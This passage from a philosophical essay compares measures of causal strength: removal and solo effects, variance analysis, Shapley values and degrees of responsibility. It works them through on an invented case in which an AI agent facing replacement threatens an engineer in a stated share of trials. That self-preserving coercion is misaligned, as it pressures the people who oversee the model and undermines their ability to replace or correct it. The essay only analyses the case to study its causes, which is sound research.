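Northcott accepts that choosing a contrast often reintroduces a value judgement. To say how much the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s contributed to the deaths of children, we must compare them with an alternative, such as milder sanctions, no sanctions, development aid or war, and people will choose among these partly on moral grounds. But Northcott argues that values then influence only which question we ask, not the answer to it.

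The reply works for each cause's strength on its own, but less well for a ranking. A developer can play down its safety training by comparing it with slightly better training, and a customer can do the same for its own choices by comparing its agent with a nearly identical one. The ranking will then mislead even if each figure is accurate. The definition doesn't specify how large a change in the pretraining text is a fair match for a given change in the situation.

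A partial remedy is to check which parts of a ranking hold under every contrast that people seriously propose. In the invented case, the safety training ranks above the pretraining text whichever contrast is used for the situation. The situation's own rank depends on that contrast, so a report should give both figures.

Other critics may object that some contrasts make no sense, such as comparing a room's temperature with no temperature at all. In such cases, Northcott advises comparing the actual level with some other definite level. Pretraining also needs a definite alternative. A network without any pretraining would produce little but gibberish and would threaten nobody. Measured against no pretraining, pretraining therefore has the largest possible removal effect in this failure and every other, and it deserves just as much credit for everything the model does well. That figure is correct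 but useless. Northcott takes the same view of gravity, which is necessary for political revolutions. He sees no need to deny its strength as a cause, since people can simply leave it out of their explanations.

A more practical problem is that a vague contrast gives a vague strength. "If the model had had better training" could mean almost anything. Even "the same text with the stories removed" leaves open whether the developer trains on less text or replaces the stories with something else. Whether this affects the ranking depends on how much the failure rate varies across the reasonable versions of the contrast. If the rates were between 28% and 32%, the removal effect of the stories would be between 28 and 32 points, and the safety training, at 36 points, would still rank higher. If they were between 20% and 40%, the removal effect would be between 20 and 40 points, and it would be unclear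 which mattered more until someone made the contrast more precise.

The hardest objection is that a probability depends on how we classify the case, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Northcott's own chance of getting cancer looks low if he classes himself as a thin man with a healthy lifestyle, and high if he classes himself as a man with a family history of the disease. Neither class seems more correct, so his "real" chance seems arbitrary, and any causal strength calculated from it would be arbitrary too. Northcott answers that some theories of probability claim to avoid the problem, that biologists use such probabilities all the time, and that real disputes seldom depend on it. His answer shows that ranking causes is no worse off than much of science, but it doesn't solve the problem.

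Language models avoid part of this problem. A model usually picks each word at random, according to probabilities fixed by its weights, its settings and the text so far. One exact scenario therefore has a definite chance of producing a threat, which a developer can estimate by running the scenario many times. The problem returns with a looser description, such as "an agent facing replacement", which covers many cases. A threat rate of 60% could be an average of cases in which the model nearly always makes threats and cases in which it seldom does. A developer that tested a different mix of cases would get a different rate, and possibly a different ranking of causes.

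### Which possibilities are open

In *Apt Causal Models and the Relativity of Actual Causation*, McDonald bases causal relativism on the way philosophers use causal models. A causal model is a set of variables with equations for how some of them depend on others. Each variable's values must be mutually exclusive and cover all the alternatives. McDonald argues that whether they do depends on which possibilities one allows.

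One example is a pigeon called Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things and lives in the yard of a factory that makes only scarlet and cyan paint chips. She sees a scarlet chip and pecks it. Whether she pecked because it was red depends on which other chips she could have seen. If we hold the factory's workings fixed, any red chip would be scarlet and she would peck it. If the chip could have been any colour, she would have ignored most shades of red. Another example has two lamps on one switch, wired so that only one can be on at a time. With that wiring, a model needs only one variable, for which lamp is on. If we allow for an extra wire, both could be on together, and the model needs a variable for each.

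Every agent in the eight rows of the invented table faces replacement, just as every red chip in the factory yard is scarlet. Within those rows, it is true that if this model works as an agent, it makes threats in 60% of trials. The extra test showed that this claim is false once there can be agents that nobody plans to replace. It also split the situation into two factors, working as an agent and facing replacement.

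McDonald describes the view as realism about causation without objectivity, because there is no uniquely correct causal structure. These causal facts are still objective in the sense adopted in the first section.

In *Causation*, Spohn argues that if causal claims hold only relative to a model, and causation is bound up with notions that are themselves relative to a subject, then its objectivity is at least in doubt, and philosophers must establish it rather than presuppose it. A compass bearing is objective even though it is relative to north, but this comparison answers the doubt about models better than the doubt about subjects. For failure rates, though, investigators with opposed interests can establish objectivity in a modest way by running the same versions of an AI model and seeing whether their counts agree.

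### What a ranking claim must state

Northcott concludes that anyone who weighs causes should be clear about five things: C₁, C₀, E₁, E₀ and W. For an AI failure, they amount to this:

- what counts as the failure, and which other outcome the claim contrasts it with;
- the actual level of each cause in the ranking, and its contrast;
- the background conditions, including whether later stages of training and use stay as they turned out.

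If the figures are rates, the claim must also specify the set of trials that produced them.

"The model threatened the engineer mainly because of its pretraining" doesn't specify the test scenarios or the alternatives being compared. With the invented figures, a checkable version would be, "In these test scenarios, where an agent with chat-only safety training faces replacement, removing stories about scheming AIs from the pretraining text lowers the rate of threats from 60% to 30%. Keeping the stories and adding tools to the safety training lowers it to 24%." Someone who doubts this can build the two versions and count the threats. If the figures hold up, the original sentence was wrong about these comparisons, because adding tools to the safety training reduced threats more than removing the stories did.

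## Why interacting causes may have no separate shares

The removal effects of the three factors in the invented table (48, 36 and 30 points) add up to 114, nearly twice the failure rate of 60%, so they can't be shares of that rate. Yet people often ask for shares. The Texas forms had jurors give each party a percentage of causation, which presupposes that a harm divides among its causes with nothing left over and nothing counted twice.

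### What a cause contributed and what difference it made

Whether we can divide an effect into shares among its causes depends on how the causes combine. In *Apportioning causal responsibility* (1994, first published in 1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober distinguishes what a cause contributed to an effect from what difference it made. His simplest case is a particle that gravity and electricity both accelerate. Newton's law of gravity gives the gravitational force and Coulomb's law gives the electric force. From each force we can calculate the acceleration it produces, which is its contribution. To find the difference gravity made, we ask how the particle would have accelerated without it.

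For the particle, the two questions have the same answer, because its acceleration is the sum of what each force would produce alone. Suppose both forces push the same way, with gravity adding 6 units of acceleration and electricity adding 4. Without gravity, the particle would lose 6 of its 10 units, and with gravity alone it would have 6. We can therefore say that gravity supplied 60% of the acceleration.

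Sober contrasts this with the height of a person called Jane. Neither her genes nor her environment would have produced any height without the other, so neither contributed a separate share of her centimetres. We can still ask which made more difference. Would Jane's height have changed more with different genes and the same environment, or with the same genes and a different environment?

The answer depends on which other genes and upbringings we use for comparison. Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, works through a similar case with corn plants, also adapted from Sober. A plant grown with the best fertiliser reaches 145 cm. With the two other fertilisers on sale, it would have averaged 100 cm, so the fertiliser made a difference of 45 cm. The two other strains on sale would have averaged 137.5 cm with the best fertiliser, so the strain made a difference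 of only 7.5 cm. If the other fertilisers had been good and the other strains very stunted, the ranking could have been reversed, even though this plant would have grown in exactly the same way.

Sober concludes that "even if causality is local, the magnitude of causality need not be." The causes of the plant's growth were in and around it, but how much each one mattered depends partly on what alternatives were available. Northcott replies that other plants only help us estimate how this one would have grown, which is arguably a local fact. This reply works once someone has chosen the alternative, but nothing inside the plant determines that choice. The same is true of an AI model, whose weights may determine how it behaves in an ordinary chat, but not whether an ordinary chat is the right comparison.

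A cause can also contribute without making a difference, as the morphine overdose did. In another of Sober's examples, Holmes shoots Moriarty dead while Watson stands ready to fire if Holmes doesn't. Northcott thinks the puzzle comes from mixing two comparisons. Holmes's shot made all the difference compared with nobody firing, but none compared with Watson firing instead.

### Bricks and mortar

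The best-known argument against dividing an effect among its causes comes from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006, a reprint of a 1974 article) first distinguishes two tasks. One is to find out which of two alternative causes was at work. For instance, if a threatening email leaves an AI agent's account, either the agent or an intruder may have written it. The other is to divide a result among several causes that worked together.

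Lewontin thinks the second task is impossible for a single event if the causes interact. If two men lay bricks to build a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each man laid. If one man mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and bricks. He finds it even more absurd to say how many inches of a man's height came from his genes.

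Sober proposed that causes must be commensurable in how they produce an effect before we can ask how much each contributed. This would explain why bricks and mortar, which have no common unit, have no separate shares. If he were right, we couldn't say how much each cause contributed to an AI failure either, because nobody can convert stories about scheming machines into an equivalent number of email permissions.

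Northcott (2005), in *Comparing apples with oranges*, argues that a common unit is neither necessary nor sufficient for comparing causes. Suppose an owner calls a small dog across a windy heath, and it starts back just as a huge gust blows it the same way. The call and the gust have no common unit, but we can still compare how far each one moved the dog. Now suppose that two lightning bolts strike a pool of chemicals together and start a reaction that neither had enough energy to start alone. We can measure both bolts in units of energy, and one has more, but neither mattered more to whether the reaction happened.

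Northcott's test is whether the effects are separable, which requires that at least one cause could have produced some of the effect alone. The factors in the invented table pass this test, since the stories alone produce a failure rate of 6%. Passing is enough for the factors to differ in strength, but they must meet a stricter condition for each to have its own share of the 60%.

### Additivity

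Causes are additive if the effect of changing each one is the same whatever the others are. For the three factors in the table, this means that there are fixed numbers a, b and c such that, in every row,

failure rate = baseline + a·D + b·T + c·X.

D is 1 if the pretraining text is rich in stories and 0 if not. T is 1 if the gap in safety training is present and 0 if not, and X is defined the same way for the situation. The baseline is the rate with all three factors absent. If the formula held, each factor's solo effect would equal its removal effect, and the three effects would add up to the rise above the baseline, so everyone could read a, b and c as shares.

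The invented table violates the formula badly. The solo effects are 6 points for data, 3 for tuning and 0 for context, so adding them predicts the following rates:

| Factors present (invented example) | Rate if effects were additive | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data and tuning | 9% | 12% |
| Data and context | 6% | 24% |
| Tuning and context | 3% | 30% |
| All three | 9% | 60% |

Of the 60 points in the last row, 51 appear only when factors occur together. Solo effects leave out these 51 points, so they add up to just 9. Removal effects count many of the 51 more than once, because a threat that needed both the stories and the situation would disappear if either were removed.

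The effects of context and the gap in safety training can't be made additive by measuring failures on another scale, the way taking logarithms turns multiplication into addition. Context leaves the failure rate at 0% when the safety training has no gap, but raises it from 3% to 30% when there is one. On any scale that puts higher rates above lower ones, the first change is zero and the second isn't.

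We could also try to get shares by removing the factors one at a time and crediting each with the fall it causes. If we remove context first, the rate falls from 60% to 12%. Removing tuning then takes it to 6%, and removing data takes it to zero, so context gets 80% of the credit and the others get 10% each. If we instead remove data first, the rate falls to 30%, and removing tuning takes it to zero, so data and tuning get half the credit each and context gets none. Shapley values give a single set of shares by averaging over every order, but those shares are a result of the averaging and didn't exist before it.

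Real causes often interact. Lewontin plotted how well fruit-fly larvae from different genetic lines survived at three temperatures. Many of the curves crossed, so the line that survived better at one temperature could do worse at another. Tice and colleagues' experiment may show a similar interaction. Training on extra documents about misbehaving AIs made a model worse before fine-tuning but better afterwards. If that reversal wasn't chance, whether the documents help or hurt depends on the later training.

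People still assume additivity, for example in some methods for dividing a model's behaviour among its training stages. Lewontin considers several reasons. One is that additivity is the simplest hypothesis, but he calls this reason a mere prejudice. Another is that it gives a first approximation, as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. He answers that the approximation is good only near its starting point, so we can't use it to predict the effect of a large change.

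### Dividing variation instead of the effect

If a single effect can't be divided into shares among its causes, perhaps the differences between cases can. Statisticians divide such differences using analysis of variance. Variance measures how widely a set of results is spread, by averaging their squared distances from the mean.

Suppose a laboratory tests four versions of the invented model, all of them as agents facing replacement. They cover every combination of pretraining text and safety training, and they fail at rates of 0%, 24%, 30% and 60%. The analysis has four steps:

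1. Find the mean of the four rates, which is 28.5%.
2. Find the mean for each level of a factor. The two versions with chat-only safety training average 45% and the other two average 12%. Both figures are 16.5 points from the overall mean, so tuning accounts for a variance of 16.5², or about 272. The same sum for data gives about 182.
3. Find the total variance, which is about 457. The 2 or so that the two factors don't account for is the interaction between them.
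4. Divide each part by the total. Tuning explains about 60% of the variance, data about 40% and their interaction less than 1%.

These percentages add up to 100, but context gets no share because it was the same in all four tests. If a second laboratory tested only models with chat-only safety training and varied the data and the context, context would explain about 74% of the variance and tuning none. The result also depends on how common each situation is. If the second laboratory drew its cases from ordinary use, and only one in a hundred involved an agent facing replacement, data would explain more than context.

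| Set-ups compared (invented example) | Data | Tuning | Context | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents facing replacement; data and tuning vary evenly | 40% | 60% | 0% | under 1% |
| All chat-only safety training; data and context vary evenly | 20% | 0% | 74% | 6% |
| The same, but only 1 case in 100 is an agent facing replacement | 59% | 0% | 38% | 3% |
| All three factors vary evenly | 20% | 24% | 36% | 20% |

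The causal facts are the same in every row, and only the mix of cases changes. This is why Lewontin calls analysis of variance "local", meaning that it describes a particular population at a particular time. He complains that its users, almost without noticing, stopped asking what causes an outcome and started asking what explains deviations from the average.

In human genetics, this mistake led some people to conclude from a high heritability for intelligence that better schooling could do little. Heritability is the proportion of a trait's variance that genetic differences explain. Lewontin answers that even a trait with a heritability of 100% can change completely with a simple change of environment, which is why some inborn disorders of metabolism can be treated.

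The same mistake is easy to make when comparing AI models. Safety researchers often test many models in one scenario. In the first row of the table, such a comparison attributes none of the variance to the scenario, yet moving the worst model to an ordinary chat would cut its failure rate from 60% to 12%. Similarly, if every developer pretrained on much the same web text, pretraining would explain little of the difference between their products, even if changing that text would improve all of them. Tice and colleagues gave their four models the same fine-tuning, so fine-tuning alone could not explain any difference between the finished models. They could measure its effect only because they had also tested the models before fine-tuning.

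The first row also shows how a narrow comparison can hide interaction. Within the agent task, the effects of data and tuning nearly add, and interaction explains under 1% of the variance. Both factors interact strongly with context, but this doesn't appear in the row because context never varies there. An analyst who saw only the 1% figure might conclude that the causes of the failure simply add. Lewontin warns against this inference because a narrow range of environments in a population usually makes interaction look much smaller than it is.

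Removing a source of variation also doesn't always reduce the variation. In the second row, the failure rates have a variance of about 474. If every developer switched to text rich in stories, differences in pretraining text would disappear, but the variance would rise to 576, because the remaining rates would be 12% and 60%. If they all removed the stories instead, the variance would fall to about 182. We need the full table of rates to predict either result. Lewontin thinks such a table, which geneticists call a norm of reaction, is the proper object of study.

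### Strength without shares

In *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, Northcott (2008) extends Lewontin's criticism. His main complaint is that analysis of variance (ANOVA) does not allow for a contrast. In his plant example, where a field has equal numbers of three breeds and three fertilisers, ANOVA gives fertiliser 36 times as much weight as breed. But suppose the farmer can afford either to switch entirely to the best breed or to raise the share of plants that get the best fertiliser from a third to 40%. Switching breeds adds 5 units to the average height and the extra fertiliser adds 3, so she should spend her money on breed, even though ANOVA gives it less weight.

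The technique also measures how much an effect varies, although people usually care about its level. If a factor makes every model fail more often by the same amount, the variation between models stays the same. The technique also applies only to groups, so it can't show how much a cause mattered to one plant.

Interaction can make the advice even worse. In another of Northcott's examples, a farmer with an old greenhouse and an old plant strain gets a yield of 4. A new greenhouse would raise it to 6, a new strain would raise it to 8, and both together would lower it to 2. She can afford only one, so she should buy the strain. But averaged over both greenhouses, the old and new strains each yield 5, so in an analysis of variance the strain has no effect and the greenhouse seems to matter more. A full analysis would attribute 80% of the variance to interaction, which should warn a careful reader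 not to rely on the averages. To know which to buy, though, the farmer would still have to subtract her current yield from the yield she would get with each purchase.

Northcott rejects the idea that interaction makes causal strength meaningless, even for a single event. His example is the Nazis' rise to power. Suppose, for illustration, that mass unemployment, Hitler's charisma and widespread anti-Semitism together made a Nazi government 80% likely, while any one of them alone made it only 5% likely. Without unemployment the probability would have been 10%, without Hitler's charisma 20% and without anti-Semitism 30%. Each cause's strength is how far the probability falls without it, which gives 70, 60 and 50 percentage points. These add up to 180, but Northcott sees nothing wrong with that, since no single cause gets credit for more than the whole effect.

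Critics object that the result depends on which cause we remove first. Once unemployment is gone, anti-Semitism makes much less difference, and vice versa. Northcott answers that a cause's strength depends on the surrounding conditions, so each cause has several strengths and no order of removal is better than another. Elsewhere, Northcott traces the puzzle to the idea of "a fixed pie of causal credit", when many causes can be strong at once, or none.

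Northcott presents this as a challenge to the orthodox view that we can't apportion an individual's height between genes and environment. But the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because apportioning can mean two things. One is dividing a total into parts. Lewontin is right that interacting causes don't allow this, and Northcott's causal strengths don't supply the parts. The other is finding how much the result would have changed under a stated alternative, which Northcott is right to say we can do even when causes interact. His strengths can even be taken directly from the table of outcomes that Lewontin recommends.

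He is less convincing when he rejects Sober's view that different sciences apportion responsibility differently and claims that a single formula covers both physics and biology. His formula measures the difference a cause made in both. But the contrast Sober noticed remains, because the differences made by gravity and electricity add up to the particle's total acceleration, while those made by genes and environment don't add up to Jane's height.

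### Which claims survive interaction

When causes interact, the failure rate can't be split into separate percentages for each cause. "The failure was 50% pretraining, 30% safety training and 20% deployment" isn't even a rough estimate, because the invented 60% has no true division into shares, and running more trials wouldn't produce one.

But a percentage can describe a cause's strength without being a share of the effect. Northcott allows us to divide a cause's strength by the total effect, which in the invented case gives 80% for the situation, 60% for the safety training and 50% for the pretraining text. "The situation accounts for 80% of the threats" is true if it means that changing the situation alone would prevent 80% of them. That doesn't leave only 20% for the other causes, because changing the safety training alone would prevent 60%. Anyone who reports such figures should say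 that they don't add up to 100%.

Approximate shares can also make sense within a narrower question. Among agents facing replacement, the stories raise the failure rate by 24 points if the safety training includes tools and by 30 if it doesn't. The gap in safety training raises it by 30 points without the stories and by 36 with them. An investigator who takes the agent task for granted can fairly say that the stories account for 40–50% of the 60 points and the gap for 50–60%. These shares don't measure the effect of the agent task, without which most of the 60 points would disappear.

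Claims about the difference a stated change makes remain valid when causes interact, even if the claim covers several changes at once. For example, fixing both the pretraining text and the safety training would lower the rate from 60% to zero, a fall of 60 points, although their separate removal effects add up to 66. We can also still rank the causes by such differences, as long as we state the conditions. The situation ranks first and the pretraining text last by removal effect, but the order is reversed when we rank by solo effect.

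## Rival measures of causal importance and whether one is right

In the invented table, removal effects and solo effects rank the same three factors in opposite orders. Philosophers, psychologists and mathematicians have proposed several other measures of how much a cause mattered, and some of these give yet other orders. If one measure were correct, a ranking of causes would be true whenever it matched that measure, but if none is, "this cause mattered more" may be neither true nor false until someone specifies a measure.

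### Necessity and sufficiency

*How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) sorts most measures into two families. Some measure how close a cause came to being necessary for the effect, and others how close it came to being sufficient, or enough by itself. In the paper's example, lightning starts a forest fire while a careless smoker is nearby. The oxygen was more necessary than the lightning, because there could have been no fire without oxygen, while the smoker might well have started one without the lightning. But the lightning was closer to sufficient, because it made a fire very likely, whereas forests always contain oxygen and seldom burn.

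In the invented table, the removal effect (48 points for context, 36 for tuning and 30 for data) measures how close a cause is to being necessary, and the solo effect (0, 3 and 6 points) measures how close it is to being sufficient. A company whose agent is already making threats needs the removal effects, because it may be able to change only one of the causes. A developer considering one risky change to a safe product needs the solo effect of that change.

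The solo effect measures how close a factor comes to being sufficient when all the other factors are at their contrasts. We can also measure closeness to sufficiency with the other factors as common as they normally are. Lightning would burn nothing without oxygen, but we call it nearly sufficient for a fire because oxygen is normally there. Suppose that in the invented model each factor is present half the time, independently of the others. The failure rate then averages 28.5% when the agent faces replacement, 26.25% when the safety training has the gap, and 25.5% when the pretraining text has the stories. Context now ranks first, although its solo effect is zero. Anyone who ranks causes by sufficiency therefore has to say how common the other causes are.

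### Adding causes in order

Another method adds the factors in order of development and credits each with the resulting rise in the failure rate. As with removing the factors one at a time, the result depends on the order. In order of development, data and tuning get 6 points each and context gets 48. In the opposite order, context gets nothing and the other two get 30 each.

A measure of causal importance could take account of the order in which events happened, as the psychologist Barbara Spellman's 1997 model of causal judgement does. *Attributing Responsibility* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2013) illustrates her model with a coin game. Jones and Cooper each toss a coin, and each wins $1,000 if the coins match. Jones tosses heads, then Cooper tosses tails. Jones's toss left their chance of winning at 50%, while Cooper's cut it to zero, so only Cooper is responsible under Spellman's model.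 Most people seem to think this way, since 92% of participants in an earlier study expected Jones to blame Cooper more than Cooper would blame Jones. Yet the two tosses have the same removal effect, because Jones and Cooper would have won if either coin had landed the other way.

The model has trouble with other cases. Suppose Sarah slips a lethal poison into Bill's beer and Jack shoots him dead on his way home. The poison had already made Bill's death almost certain, so the model gives nearly all the credit to Sarah. When the psychologist David Mandel tested a similar story, participants rated the later act, which killed the victim, as the more important cause.

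Spellman's model also starts from what people expect, rather than from a row in which every factor is absent. Suppose everyone had expected the invented model to have filtered pretraining text, chat-only safety training and a job as an agent facing replacement. Choosing the text with the stories would then raise the expected failure rate from 30% to 60%, and the later stages would add nothing because they went as expected. Data would get all the credit, even though the same order of events gave context 48 points.

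### Shapley values

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a group's winnings among its members without favouring any order. For causes, the Shapley value is a factor's added effect averaged over every order in which the factors could come in. With three factors there are six orders:

| Order of introduction (invented example) | Data | Tuning | Context |
|---|---|---|---|
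| Data, tuning, context | 6 | 6 | 48 |
| Data, context, tuning | 6 | 36 | 18 |
| Tuning, data, context | 9 | 3 | 48 |
| Tuning, context, data | 30 | 3 | 27 |
| Context, data, tuning | 24 | 36 | 0 |
| Context, tuning, data | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 17.5 | 19 | 23.5 |

The averages add up to 60. In general, if v(S) is the failure rate when only the factors in a set S are present, and there are n factors, the Shapley value of factor i is

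φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ].

The sum covers every set S of the other factors, including the empty set, and |S| is the number of factors in S. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i. With three factors, the solo effect gets a third of the weight, the removal effect gets a third, and the two cases in between share the remaining third, so the Shapley value is a compromise between sufficiency and necessity.

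Its main attraction is a theorem. Shapley proved that this is the only method that meets four conditions, or axioms. They are natural for players who share a prize, but each assumes something about causes:

- Efficiency: the values add up to the whole rise, here from 0% to 60%. This assumes that there is a total to divide, which is exactly what is in doubt when causes interact.
- Symmetry: two factors that would add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same value. This assumes that only the failure rates matter, and not when a factor came in or how it led to the failure.
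- Null player: a factor that never changes the rate gets zero. This is hard to dispute if the table covers everything, but a factor that works only alongside something nobody varied will also get zero.
- Additivity: if one outcome is the sum of two others, a factor's value for it is the sum of its values for those two. This assumes a scale on which adding outcomes makes sense.

Rejecting a condition can change the figures. A developer who rejects symmetry could count only the actual order of development and return to 6, 6 and 48. One who rejects efficiency could give equal weight to the four combinations of the other two factors being present or absent, as the Penrose–Banzhaf index of voting power does. Data would then get 17.25, tuning 18.75 and context 23.25, which add up to 59.25.

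The choice of scale can even reverse the Shapley ranking. Suppose the developer puts each version through ten independent trials and records only whether it made any threat. If the rate per trial is p, the chance of at least one threat is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰. A rate of 6% becomes a chance of about 46%, and 60% becomes almost 100%. The Shapley values are now about 40 points for data, 31 for tuning and 29 for context, the reverse of the earlier order, although the models are the same. Removal effects and solo effects still rank the factors as before, because those rankings depend only on which versions have higher rates, and a version with a higher rate per trial also has a higher chance of at least one threat in ten trials.

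A Shapley value also doesn't predict what any particular change would do. Moving the invented model from the agent task to an ordinary chat would lower its failure rate by 48 points, about twice the Shapley value of the context. Shapley values may suit people who have agreed to divide a bill and want a consistent rule, but they are the wrong figures for an engineer choosing a fix.

### Degrees of responsibility

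Elections pose a problem for removal effects. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, but the votes together produced the victory. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, deal with this by counting how many other things would have to change before the vote in question became decisive. If that number is k, the voter's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1).

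In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch sides to make the result 6–5, and then any one of the winner's remaining votes would be decisive. Each voter's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/6. If the result is 6–5 to begin with, each of the six winning voters has a degree of 1. Those degrees add up to 6, so they aren't shares of a single total. Halpern warns in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) that the degree of responsibility "does not act like probability at all".

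The measure requires an outcome that either happens or doesn't, so it can't apply directly to a failure rate. It can apply if there is a limit on that rate. Suppose a company withdraws any model that makes threats in more than 20% of trials. The invented model does so in 60%, so it is withdrawn. An ordinary chat would have kept the rate down to 12%, so changing the context alone would have prevented the withdrawal, and context gets a degree of 1. Removing the stories alone would have left the rate at 30%. It would have prevented the withdrawal only if the safety training had also included tools. Because that is one additional change, data gets 1/2, and tuning gets 1/2 by the same reasoning. With a limit of 5% all three factors would get 1/2, and with a limit of 40% they would all get 1. The company's choice of limit therefore affects whether context ranks first or ties with the other two.

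Unlike Shapley values, this measure can reflect how the outcome came about. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle. Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1/2 and Billy's is 0. If we compute Shapley values only from which throws would have been enough to break the bottle, each child gets 1/2.

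But the modeller's choices also matter. Suzy gets 1/2 because her throw is decisive only if we imagine Billy not throwing. If the model also lets us imagine that Billy throws and somehow misses, no other change is needed, as his stone never actually touched the bottle, and Suzy gets 1. Halpern therefore makes her degree depend on which settings the model allows.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, using what people believed, and don't mean the responsibility measure to settle who deserves blame. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but nobody knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

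### The case against degrees

Some philosophers conclude from this variety that the causes of a single event don't come in degrees. The dispute matters in the ethics of war. As Sartorio explains in *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees*, prominent theorists argue that civilians aren't legitimate targets because they typically contribute very little to an unjust war. That argument works only if causal contributions come in degrees. In *More of a Cause?* (2019), Sartorio argues that causal contributions only seem to come in degrees, and that we can explain away this appearance.

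Sartorio's central puzzle, as Illari and colleagues describe it, compares two shootings. In the first, two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have been enough to kill the victim. In the second, it takes both bullets. If we measure contribution by necessity, each assassin contributed more in the second case, because the victim would have survived without his shot, but if we measure it by sufficiency, he contributed more in the first, because his bullet alone would have killed. Sartorio sees no general way to decide between these answers. Other measures don't help much. Chockler and Halpern's measure gives each assassin a score of 1 when it took both bullets and 1/2 when either was enough, while his Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases.

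Baron and colleagues attack the main reason for believing in degrees, which they call the Practice Argument:

1. A certain practice is reasonable, such as making one wrongdoer pay more than another.
2. The practice is reasonable only if causation comes in degrees.
3. So causation comes in degrees.

They accept the first step and reject the second. In one of their examples, taken from Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid near a lake. All of X's liquid ends up in the lake, all of Y's evaporates, and only a drop of Z's gets in. X seems more to blame for the pollution than Z. We could say that X "was more of a cause" of the pollution, but we could equally say that X "caused more of it", in which case the pollution comes in degrees but the causing doesn't.

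A death has no parts in this sense, so nobody can cause more of it than anyone else. For such cases, Baron and colleagues use other things that come in degrees, such as how hard each attacker hit, how much of the planning each did, or how negligent each company director was. If someone says that X was more of a cause than Y, we can ask what makes that true. If the answer is, for example, that the outcome was less likely without X, we can use that fact directly to decide who owes more. Baron and colleagues call this "cutting out the middleman".

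Rewording helps less when causes interact, even if the effect has parts. We can't count how many of the invented model's threats each factor caused, the way we can count litres in the lake, because the removal effects add up to more than the total number of threats. We can still report those effects without asking which factor was more of a cause, which is what cutting out the middleman involves.

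The same strategy would also let us drop causation altogether and talk only about what depends on what. Baron and colleagues acknowledge this and give a further reason for dropping degrees of causation in particular, using the writing of their own paper as an example. Suppose A had the guiding idea but did almost no work, B put in the most hours on tasks anyone could have done, and C wrote most of the words. A was the most necessary, and B perhaps came closest to being sufficient. All these facts matter, for instance in deciding who deserves thanks and who should do the revisions. But we can't say who contributed most until we specify what we are comparing, and "amount of causing" doesn't specify it.

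### The case for degrees

Some philosophers, including Huzeyfe Demirtas, defend degrees of causation by pointing to science. He argues that when people ask which policy contributed most to the spread of Covid-19, they are asking which policy was more of a cause of it. If the question is reasonable, causation must come in degrees. This is a version of the Practice Argument, and the same objection works against it, since an epidemiologist can report how many infections each policy would have prevented without saying how much of a cause each one was.

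Kaiserman (2016), in *Cause and Context*, makes a concession to the critics. If Alice and Bob join hands around a tree, they surround it together, and it makes no sense to say that Alice surrounded it more than Bob did. But if she has longer arms, she contributed more to the surrounding. Causing, according to Kaiserman, is also all or nothing, while several events can contribute to one causing in different degrees. When a set of causes jointly made an effect certain, the contribution of each cause C is

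P(effect given C) / the sum of these probabilities for all the causes in the set.

His main example is a committee that votes unanimously not to replace dangerous equipment, which later injures an employee. The chair has two votes, three ordinary members have one each, and a motion needs three votes to pass. Suppose each person had an even chance of voting for the motion not to replace the equipment. If the chair supported it, it would pass unless all three others opposed it, so its probability of passing was 87.5%. If an ordinary member supported it, the probability was 62.5%. The chair and one other member together had enough votes to pass the motion. As a joint cause with that member, the chair contributed 0.875 / (0.875 + 0.625), or about 0.58, and the member contributed 0.42.

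Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees instead count how many minimal winning groups each person belongs to. The chair belongs to three such groups and each ordinary member to two, which gives the chair 3/9 of the total and the others 2/9 each. The committee is simple enough to compare all the measures on it:

| Measure | Chair | Each ordinary member |
|---|---|---|
| Removal effect | 0 | 0 |
| Solo effect | 0 | 0 |
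| Chockler and Halpern | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Braham and van Hees | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Kaiserman, for a causing they share | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The figures differ widely, but no measure puts an ordinary member above the chair. Variety among measures doesn't by itself make a comparison meaningless.

Joshua Goh defends degrees of causation with a more everyday comparison in *It's Difficult to Explain Away the Appearance That Causation Comes in Degrees* (2023). Clement gets drunk after drinking moonshine and light beer, and it seems sensible to say that the moonshine was more of a cause. Goh also defends an idea Sartorio had criticised, that degrees of causation have several dimensions with no common scale. On this view, necessity and sufficiency can both be real degrees of causation even though we can't always combine them into one verdict.

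Illari and colleagues agree with Goh and argue from what scientists need. A well-known map of the causes of obesity has 108 factors and about 300 links between them. Listing every factor would explain little, so researchers need to know which ones contributed most. They can use this information without agreeing on a single measure. Nutritionists score diets in several conflicting ways and still agree that poor diets cause many chronic diseases. Similarly, exercise may affect whether a person with diabetes has an episode of low blood glucose, when it starts and how severe it is, and the person can decide which of these to focus on.

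The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Illari and colleagues accept that degrees of causation can't determine degrees of moral responsibility. Baron and colleagues accept that the quantities behind the rival measures are "genuine features of the world" and object only to calling any of them the degree of causation. The invented model fails 48 percentage points less often in an ordinary chat, whether or not we call that removal effect a degree of causation.

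Baron and colleagues also limit their criticism to single events. They find it plausible that some general causes are stronger than others, for example that smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease in a population than obesity. Rankings of what raises an AI model's failure rate are general claims of this kind. But the measures also disagree about the invented table, which contains only failure rates. If disagreement between measures is a reason to give up degrees of causation for single events, it is also a reason to doubt that general causes have one true order of strength.

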